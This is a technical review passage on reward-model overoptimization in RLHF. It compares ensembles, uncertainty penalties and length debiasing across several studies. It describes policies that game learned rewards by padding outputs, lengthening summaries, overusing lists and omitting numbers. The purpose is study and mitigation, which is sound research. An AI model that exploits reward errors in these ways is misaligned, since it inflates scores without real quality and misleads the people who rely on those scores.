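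### Spurious rewards in a world with known rules

A gold model is a learned approximation, so some experiments instead use a task whose true reward follows from exact rules. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a task for checkers that score a model's reasoning process. The model overoptimized one overly generous checker by learning to pad its output. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true faithfulness of the process fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes. If a checker is a fixed program, all of its error is center bias.

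McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied ensembles using an exactly known reward. Their environment is a 20-by-20 grid, divided into an inside and an outside room by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying inside. A program compares short stretches of behavior by their true reward, choosing the preferred one at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a network learns the reward of each cell from 2,500 such comparisons.

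One agent, the sampler, trains while the reward network is still learning and provides the behavior used in the comparisons. The researchers then freeze the learned reward and compute a new policy, the relearner, from it. The sampler mostly stays inside, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside room. The relearner has no history of staying inside and goes wherever the learned reward is highest.

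In an experiment with 20 seeds and a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. The network had assigned high rewards to cells outside for which it had hardly any data. When the reward was the mean of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble barely changed the samplers' performance.

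McKinney and colleagues used no uncertainty penalty, so the entire improvement came from the center. If the learned rewards of 200 outside cells are pure noise, independent between cells and networks, the highest lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Averaging five networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers this peak to about 1.2 of the original standard deviations. If the inside room has learned rewards above that level, the relearner stays there.

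The networks' errors are likely to be independent because each cell has its own input unit. If a cell never appears in the comparisons, the weights attached to its unit keep their random starting values, so different networks tend to assign spurious rewards to different cells. Reward models for language usually start from the same pretrained network, so their errors on new responses are less likely to be independent.

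A second experiment, with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, shows how the data can cause a failure. McKinney and colleagues trained the sampler for between 1 and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse. They think this is probably because a well-trained sampler produces almost only good behavior, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behavior to good. They used a single reward network here and did not test whether an ensemble would help. Resampling the comparisons for each ensemble member could not have supplied the missing behavior, although the members might still have disagreed about it.

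Because the true reward of every grid cell is known, this design could have detected both failures. Putting the learned rewards on a common scale, averaging them over the 20 repetitions and subtracting the true reward would give each cell's center bias. Comparing the ensemble's spread with the variation between repetitions would show whether that spread was too narrow. The published results concern the policies and the highest learned rewards, and show that averaging removed the errors that mattered for this task. They can't show how an ensemble performs with misleading raters, because the program that made the comparisons followed the true reward.

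### Learned dynamics that drift toward familiar states

In the grid, the networks disagreed about unfamiliar cells. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Unlike preference reward models, the part that predicts rewards learns from the rewards the environment gave rather than from comparisons between responses. The study is relevant because it measured ensemble disagreement, true error and the direction of the reward error on the same predictions.

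The world models turned camera images into a compact internal state and predicted the next state from the current one and the chosen action. An agent can practice on imagined sequences, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. Berger and colleagues trained five such models for each of four simulated control tasks. Alongside each model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next internal state and used the networks' disagreement as the spread.

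They then used each model to predict 50 steps, starting either from states where the ensemble agreed most or from states where it disagreed most. An extra network translated the predicted internal states into body positions, and a physics simulator carried out the same actions to show where the body would really have been. The gap between the predicted and real positions grew over the 50 steps from both sets of starting states, but the ensemble's disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starting states, and from unfamiliar ones it began high but quickly fell to the same low level.

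Berger and colleagues explain this by a pull toward familiar states. When the model starts from an unfamiliar state, its predictions drift toward internal states that were common in training, even if the real body is doing something else. The ensemble's members agree because they can predict the next step from such a state well. Their agreement is justified for that step, but the imagined state no longer matches reality. They also examined an ensemble that works directly with body positions. When it started from unfamiliar states, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, as in the usual account of ensembles. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as observations rather than definitive findings, because it rests on visual inspection of projected trajectories.

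Along with the drift, the predicted reward in imagined sequences was systematically higher than the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. When the model received a real image before each prediction, its reward predictions were accurate. The reward predictor was therefore working, and the overestimate came from the imagined states it was given. In these tasks, familiar states were often ones in which the agent was doing well, so the drift toward them was also a drift toward high rewards.

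Reward-model heads that share one frozen network could likewise agree on a high score for a strange response whose features resemble those of a common, good one, but the experiment does not test this. A reward model also scores a finished response only once, so its errors don't accumulate over steps as the world model's do over 50.

The experiment showed both a center that was too high and a spread that failed to grow with the total error. A curve of gold scores alone could not have revealed both. It is less clear how much of the overestimate is center bias in the strict sense. The agent was trained inside the same world model whose predictions the researchers tested, so it may have favored actions whose rewards that model happened to overestimate. Testing each agent's actions in the world model from a different training run would remove most of that selection effect and leave the bias the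 runs share.

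## Experiments with human preference data

If all human raters share a bias, their comparisons can pass it to every reward model trained on them, and gold-model experiments can't reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human comparisons, with enough reward models to separate errors that arise in fine-tuning from those that arise in pretraining.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

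They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size started from different random weights and saw different samples of the same web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, while a pretraining ensemble combines five that each come from a different pretrained model.

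Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, use human comparisons. In the third, writing short news summaries, the reward measures only whether the article supports the summary, and the reward models were trained on labeled pairs of texts instead of preferences.

Two larger models judged the optimized responses, and no human rated them. One was T5-XXL, fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. It predicted 79.5% of held-out human choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. On dialogue the gap was smaller, at 71.5% to 69.2%. The other judge was PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that was not trained on the comparisons and was prompted to pick the better of two responses.

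The 25 reward models for each of the two preference tasks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points.

### How other reward models score the winner

The differences appeared when one reward model (the ranker) picked the best of n responses and the other models then scored the winner. The table gives average scores at the largest n, which was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

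| Task and model size | Unselected response | Winner, by its ranker | By models with the same pretraining | By models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
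| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

For the largest summarization models, selection raised the ranker's score by 2.21 points. Other fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model scored the winners 0.25 points lower. Because those runs' own fine-tuning errors had no influence on the selection, this drop estimates the overstatement that comes from one fine-tuning run. Models with different pretraining scored the winners another 0.28 points lower, which estimates the overstatement that comes from one pretrained model. Together the two drops remove 24% of the apparent gain, and this share is between 19% and 26% in all six rows.

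The remaining 1.68 points consist of true improvement and any error common to all 25 models, and these scores can't separate the two. The common error includes the effects of quirks in the comparisons on which all 25 models trained, so not all of it is center bias.

Pretraining does not always matter most. In the largest dialogue models, the drop between fine-tuning runs (0.20) is larger than the further drop between pretrained models (0.13).

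The share of the gain that remains after a change of pretraining barely depends on n. For the largest summarization models it is 76% at both n = 2 and n = 64, and it does not fall by as much as four percentage points in any row. We would expect this if scores were normally distributed with equal variances, since the share would then equal the correlation between two models' scores for the same prompt. The overstatement grows in points as n rises, but best-of-64 shows no sign of the heavy-tailed errors that would make the true reward fall.

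Reward models can broadly agree on scores and still pick different responses. Given 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they didn't. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%, so changing only the fine-tuning seed produced more diversity among larger models.

Disagreement between the reward models also increased during reinforcement learning, so the ensemble did respond to the shift in distribution. Every 2,000 training steps on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining.

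A falling rank correlation overstates that response if the policy's summaries also become more alike. If each model's error has variance 0.3 and the true rewards of the five summaries have variance 1, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.77. If the variance of the true rewards shrinks to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.50 with no change in the errors. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with simulated labels by measuring the variance between ensemble members directly, and it grew too.

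### Optimizing against the ensembles

The next table shows best-of-n win rates, the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected response above one from the unoptimized model. The penalized rows use the mean minus one standard deviation.

| Reward | Summaries, 3 billion | Summaries, 220 million | Dialogue, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 70.0% | 80.5% |
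| Fine-tuning ensemble, penalized | 87.2% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, penalized | 89.5% | 73.1% | 79.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from averaging. The penalty helped a little with the smallest models and lowered performance on dialogue by nearly two points. In PaLM-2-Large's judgments, ensembles also beat single models on both tasks, but pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles only on summaries.

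In reinforcement learning, pretraining diversity pays off more. These are T5-XXL's scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, with a weaker KL penalty in each column to the right:

| Reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, penalized | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
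| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, penalized | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every row eventually declines, though the pretraining ensemble's mean holds up far better than the rest. At λ = 0.025, subtracting the spread helps the fine-tuning ensemble and hurts the pretraining ensemble. Some of that difference may be chance in individual runs, but these results give no sign that subtracting the spread reliably singles out the overrated responses.

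With larger reward models, T5-XXL's scores for the pretraining ensembles never declined. But the win rates judged by PaLM-2-Large fell as policies moved further from their starting point, even with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors and scored the resulting responses too highly.

### Errors that the ensembles kept

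Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs and found patterns that even pretraining ensembles failed to prevent. On dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human comparisons were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble mean, about half of responses were. On Reddit summaries, both the length and the longest sequence of characters shared with the post doubled, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The policies trained for factuality wrote shorter news summaries and left out numbers.

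According to the paper, the ensemble did not flag these responses as uncertain because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A small example shows how this can happen even as disagreement grows during training. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35 points per 100 extra characters. A summary with 100 extra characters gains 0.30 points on average, with a spread of 0.04. One with 1,000 extra characters gains 3.0 points, with a spread of 0.38. Because the gain and the spread both grow tenfold, a penalty of k times the spread would stop the optimizer from adding text only if k exceeded 7.9. If the real benefit of length stops after 200 extra characters, the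 added text is worth 0.6 points, and the other 2.4 points are an error that all five models share.

The doubling in summary length fits this account well. The labels contained a slight preference for length, the policies trained against each ensemble member all wrote longer summaries, and the final lengths were far outside the range in the data.

Extrapolation from the raters' preferences explains the lists less well, because the raters showed no preference for them. The reward models may have learned to favor lists from the web text used in all five pretraining runs, or from other qualities that tend to accompany lists. Only three of the five policies trained against single members reached about 50% lists. The other two members may have scored lists lower, in which case the spread indicated a problem that the mean did not reflect, or their policies may have found other ways to score highly.

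The missing numbers look like a different problem. A summary that makes fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article, so its high factuality score may be correct, but the reward left out informativeness. The center might be unbiased as an estimate of factual consistency, but it has a large bias as an estimate of overall summary quality. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, which makes sense if short, vague summaries really are factually consistent.

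### What raters favor and what models exaggerate

A preference for length can bias the center in two ways. Raters may overvalue long answers, so even a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly would overrate length. Or raters may prefer long answers only weakly, and the model may exaggerate that preference. More comparisons from the same raters can correct the model's exaggeration but not the raters' own bias.

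In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly length is related to the labels and to the learned rewards. Of their three datasets, only WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, has direct human labels.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer response preferred | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
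| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Automatic | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23 points under the Bradley-Terry model. Yet the correlation between length and reward for a given prompt is 0.72, so length accounts for about half of the variance in those rewards.

The correlation doesn't show that the model exaggerates the raters' preference for length, because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A model that had correctly learned the raters' small preference for length, and nothing else about quality, would have a correlation of 1. The WebGPT model's accuracy was 61.5%, so it hadn't learned much else. It may instead give too little weight to everything other than length.

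Singhal and colleagues found that PPO lengthened WebGPT answers from an average of 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length. A simulated judge preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Judges can favor length too, but that doesn't fully explain these win rates, because choosing the longest of eight samples gave longer answers and won only 48% of the time.

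Controlled pairs make it easier to compare reward models with people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to strengthen one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest roughly the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models trained on the same preference data.

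Human raters did prefer lists. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in only about 15%. In the training data, the structured response won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one response was structured. So a policy that writes more lists may be giving people what they choose, at least in this setting. Whether that counts as center bias depends on whether r* means what raters pick or quality in some further sense.

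For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features, the stronger version had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Part of that gap comes from comparing a model's fixed choices with people's variable ones. In the training data, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. A model that learns exactly this preference adds about 0.18 points for jargon. If two responses are otherwise equal, the model picks the one with jargon every time, although it predicts that only 54% of raters would. A model can therefore favor jargon in every such choice even when its weight on jargon is small and accurate.

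The opposite signs are harder to explain away. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise that raters value, so that a model learns to reward the jargon itself. The rewritten pairs separate jargon from expertise, and people did not favor the jargon in them. The people who judged these pairs did not provide the training labels, so a difference in taste between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

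### Why simulated labels gave a better result

Using simulated labels, Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles stopped overoptimization in best-of-n and, with a small KL penalty, in PPO. In both studies, averaging helped and reinforcement learning was the harder case. Several factors could explain why their conclusions differ.

The most important difference from the simulated experiments is the kind of error in the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and part of the resulting error differed between ensemble members, so averaging could reduce it. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) repeated the simulated experiments with ensembles of ten small models and found that the benefit shrank once fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. Averaging also helps with the random errors in human labels, but human raters make some errors in the same direction, and averaging doesn't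 remove those.

The choice of evaluator matters almost as much. T5-XXL resembles a gold model in that it follows the same labels as the reward models, and by its scores the larger pretraining ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization. Evaluation with PaLM-2-Large and a reading of the outputs gave worse results.

Eisenstein and colleagues also optimized more thoroughly. They trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each λ, whereas Coste and colleagues recorded scores during training. A policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence, so it may also have exploited fewer of the reward model's errors.

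Finally, the human-data experiments fixed k at 1, while Coste and colleagues tuned their penalty weight. Tuning can make up for a spread that is too narrow everywhere. But such a spread is unlikely to explain the long summaries if the members agreed on length as closely as in the example above, where even k = 7 would have been too small.

### Newer reward models

Later studies have tested parts of this picture on newer models, without pretraining new ones from scratch. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models do not all extrapolate a preference for longer answers. It tested five models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. For grade-school math problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of about 170 words and with a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. All five models had a length bias,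 but its direction varied. An older model based on DeBERTa favored the padded answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The direction of the error therefore depends on the training data, not on how neural networks extrapolate in general. The members of an ensemble that mixed the old model with the new ones would disagree about length, and their spread would reveal the problem. But three of the five models came from one developer's training pipeline, and an ensemble of those three could easily agree on too large a penalty for length.

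All five models erred by scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with an admission of doubt. Adding the admission to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerate a preference or reproduce one that raters have.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison of pretraining runs to models from different companies. They scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships. To rule out differences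 in the preference data as the cause, they trained new reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking.

Increasing the training data to about 100,000 comparisons made the gap between Llama and Gemma small, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. These experiments don't establish which ranking is right, but they show that an error from pretraining can persist even when models are trained on identical comparisons. An ensemble can reveal such an error only if its members have different base models. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models, so members of an ensemble of the highest-ranked models would often have shared a base model.

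Mixing model families does not guarantee a reliable average either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen model learned to solve math problems with the average verdict of four language models from different families as its reward. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it declined while the average verdict kept improving. The problems have known correct answers, so the evaluators' tastes cannot explain the decline. However, the judges were prompted general-purpose models, and one of them was the model being trained. Reward models trained on preferences might be more reliable.

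Afrin and Shihab ran a smaller best-of-32 test on math problems with five evaluators. Compared with the average single evaluator, the mean of all five reduced the overstatement of the winner's score by 0.107 points but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.8 percentage points. At least one of the 32 candidates was correct for 37% of the test problems, and the five-evaluator mean picked a correct one for 10%. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty raised that to 10.8%, or one more problem out of 120.

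## Interventions that widen the spread or correct the center

Replacing a single reward model with an ensemble changes both the center and the spread, so if the policy improves, developers can't tell which change helped. To separate the effects, they can change only the reported spread and keep every response's center fixed. Any drop in overoptimization then comes from the spread. They can likewise measure the center's effect by removing a known bias from it without changing the spread.

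A successful repair of the spread doesn't prove that the center was unbiased, because a penalty can offset a center bias wherever the spread is larger on overrated responses. Running one ensemble with and without a penalty tests whether its spread is useful at all. To test whether a wider spread is more useful, researchers need to compare penalized runs with the narrow and wide spreads, each at its best penalty weight k, because widening every spread by the same factor is equivalent to raising k.

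### Training ensemble members to differ

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix of the language model frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A projects the layer's input onto a few directions, and B maps the result to the layer's output. An ensemble of adapters adds few parameters, but its members tend to be alike. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a training term that pushes them apart. The term stacks the A matrices of all five members and rewards a large ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If each adapter uses r perpendicular directions with equal weight, the ratio is √r when all five use the same directions and √(5r), more than twice as large, when all 5r directions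 are perpendicular.

The term acts on the directions the adapters read, but not on the scores they give. Length probably leaves traces in many directions, so adapters that read different ones can still all overrate long answers. The preference loss doesn't connect the spread to the error either, because it contains only the mean of the five scores. If one adapter raises a response's score by a point and another lowers it by a point, the loss stays the same. The spread could therefore be wide where the center is right, and only an experiment can show whether the spread is useful.

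Zhai and colleagues ran two experiments. For Reddit summaries, a 6-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, the reward models had 350 million parameters, and the policy had 1.3 billion. For dialogue, they used human comparisons, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models for both the reward model and the policy, and a separate 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. The diversity term also changed the center slightly. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 71.0% to 72.0% for dialogue and stayed at 69.7% for summaries.

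They then trained one policy against the mean of each ensemble and tracked the spread. With ordinary adapters, the spread rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and it was hardly different between good responses and the overoptimized ones that came later. With diverse adapters, it rose gradually throughout. No change in k can reproduce this difference in shape, but the two policies also generated different responses, which may explain part of it.

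Optimizing the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to clear overoptimization on summaries, so diversity had not corrected the center. Subtracting the ensemble's spread eliminated the decline across four seeds. Both runs used the same kind of ensemble and differed in the penalty, so this is good evidence that the spread was larger on the overrated summaries. But the paper reports no penalized run with ordinary adapters, which might have done just as well, so the benefit of widening the spread remains untested. The new method also beat standard RLHF on both tasks, but that comparison changes the reward model, the penalty and the handling of the KL term at once.

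### Distance from familiar data

An uncertainty estimate doesn't have to come from disagreement. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how far a response lies from the reward model's training data. Let e be the response's feature vector in the last layer of a single reward model. The spread is

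s = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = aI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over every preferred and rejected response in the training data, a is a small positive constant and b sets the overall scale.

Suppose the only features are length and repetition, and a = 1. In 10,000 training responses, the length feature has a typical size of 1 and the repetition feature is always 0, so M has 10,001 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response of ordinary length without repetition gets a spread of 0.01b, while one whose repetition feature is 1 gets about b, a hundred times as much. If five reward heads all give repetition the same positive weight, which the data never corrected, they agree exactly on the repetitive response and all overrate it, but the distance still gives it a large spread. Unlike disagreement among a few linear heads, the distance responds to every direction in feature space.

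The distance misses errors on answers similar to those in the data. If raters overvalue a confident tone, and confident answers are common in the data, the distance for those answers is tiny. Like the Laplace matrix, M doesn't depend on the labels. Exaggerated length is an intermediate case. The distance grows with the length feature, but only in proportion to the reward for it, so a small penalty fails, as it does when all ensemble members overrate length.

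M also omits a kind of uncertainty that the Laplace spread includes. The Laplace matrix adds up the differences between the two responses in each pair, while M adds up the responses themselves. Suppose the data contain English pairs and Ukrainian pairs but no pair with one response in each language. Both languages then count as familiar under M, although the comparisons contain no information about which should score higher.

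Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the center's absolute error is at most this spread plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response, but the errors it covers can differ between responses, and those differences affect which response wins.

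The first test of the distance measure used a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, with 30% of the labels flipped and no KL term. The distance rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less closely on Reddit summaries, and using five models didn't help. But the distance and the gap both grow during training, so they would correlate over time even if the distance couldn't identify the worse of two responses to the same prompt.

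In a test on human preferences, the researchers compared trained policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. AdvPO is the paper's own optimization method, described below.

| Comparison | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty on each response vs. PPO | 33.5%–27.0% | 50%–30% |
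| Distance penalty on each response vs. penalized ensemble | 39.5%–31.0% | 64%–26% |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

The top row comes closest to isolating the spread, because PPO uses the same kind of reward model with and without the penalty. On summaries, the penalty produced 20 more wins than losses, a little over twice the standard error of about 9. On dialogue, the difference was 13 with a standard error of 11, which could easily be chance. The comparison with the ensemble doesn't isolate the spread, because the ensemble's members had 3 billion parameters and the distance method's reward model had 7 billion, so the centers also differed.

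AdvPO penalizes the policy as a whole. An adversary picks one vector of reward weights within a fixed distance b of the trained weights, and it has to use that vector for every response. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the adversary can lower the policy's average lead over the references by at most

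b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Deviations in opposite directions cancel in the average g. Suppose half of a policy's responses are unusually formal and half are unusually casual. Penalizing each response separately lowers the scores of both halves. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because in a linear model a weight that overrates formality must underrate casualness, so no single error can inflate both. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalizing each response separately, which follows from the same averaging.

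Much of AdvPO's success on summaries seems to depend on the reference responses. AdvPO beat the version without references by 74% to 17%, almost exactly its margin over plain PPO. Good reference summaries add information about quality that neither the center nor the spread contains. AdvPO also beat a PPO baseline with references, by 55% to 39%, but that comparison can't show how much of AdvPO's advantage comes from the references. In the baseline, subtracting the references' fixed score doesn't change which policy is best, whereas in AdvPO the references determine which departures the adversary can penalize.

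The choice of checkpoint also favored AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which may well be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that the uncertainty had stopped rising. Some of the gain may therefore come from using the uncertainty to stop at a better time, which is sensible but different from penalizing it.

### Penalizing atypical answers in best-of-n

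Yu and colleagues use prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They freeze a reward model and train a second, smaller network to reproduce one of its hidden layers, using the language model's own answers to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The procedure needs no labels. The smaller network predicts the hidden layer less accurately on answers unlike those it was trained on, and its squared error becomes the penalty.

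They tested it on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The true reward is whether the final answer is correct, so any bias that the reward model learned from its raters counts as an error, unlike in experiments with a gold model. The table gives accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in parentheses. All three columns use the penalty network trained on GSM8K.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder math) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
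|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The top two rows use the same reward model, so this comparison holds the center fixed, as the Laplace-LoRA experiments did. On GSM8K, the decline from the peak was 7.7 points without the penalty and 1.5 with it. By the logic above, adding a spread was enough to prevent most of the overoptimization.

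The bottom row makes that reading doubtful, because choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward works nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. A pure measure of the reward model's uncertainty should be a weak predictor of which answer is correct. Here, typicality is itself a fairly good quality score, probably because the language model's usual answers are often right and follow the requested format. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty therefore corrects the center at least as much as it accounts for uncertainty.

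The method should therefore fail when a response's typicality doesn't match its quality. If the language model often makes a mistake that the reward model overrates, the penalty will be low because the small network will have encountered that mistake many times. An unusual solution gets a high penalty even if it is excellent.

The signal also depends on the small network's size and the features it learns to reconstruct. Larger versions reproduced the hidden layer more accurately but had slightly lower accuracy at n = 512 (78.4% and 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2% for the lightweight ones). Yu and colleagues explain that a network that reconstructs features too well does so even for unusual answers, so its error can no longer be used to detect them. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, accuracy at n = 512 did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty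 weight.

### Separating length from quality

These spreads would probably not reveal a moderate preference for length, because answer length varies in almost any set of comparisons. *ODIN* (2024) instead removes the preference from the center. The reward model has two linear heads on shared features, and the sum of their scores has to predict the raters' choices. One extra loss term increases the correlation between the length head's score and the number of tokens, and pushes the quality head's correlation with the number of tokens toward zero. Another pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle. The policy then trains on the quality score alone.

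The researchers trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. In the test comparisons, raters preferred the longer response 66% of the time.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
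| Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation between score and length almost disappears, but when raters preferred the shorter response, the quality head still scores the longer one higher more often than not. Longer answers may contain more of what raters like. The arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry model can add to all scores for a prompt could also hide a preference for length, because *ODIN* computes correlations across batches that mix prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0 and 1. Score and length have zero correlation over the four answers, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. An optimizer compares answers to the same prompt, so it would still favor length.

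Even so, policies trained on the quality head got better GPT-4 ratings than policies trained on the ordinary reward at average lengths of 210 tokens and above. The researchers trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and plotted each method's best rating at every average length. The quality head did better even though the ordinary reward had more tuning, reward clipping and an explicit penalty per token. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred those from policies trained on the quality head.

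Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a clean test of the center. Neither kind of reward model outputs a spread, so the improvement can't come from one. The length preference would also recur if developers retrained on similar data, which makes it a center bias if length has no value of its own. However, the whole reward model was trained with a different loss, so the quality head may differ in more than its treatment of length. The study also compares policies at a given length and doesn't track true reward during optimization, so it shows that correcting the center gave better policies but not that it stopped a decline in true reward.

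Forcing the correlation between the quality score and length to zero requires a strong assumption. If detailed answers are better on average, the true reward correlates with length, and a score without that correlation underrates detail. Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in some newer reward models.

### Averaging weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) merges several reward models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, by averaging their weights instead of their scores. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives one score and no spread, so any benefit comes from a more accurate center.

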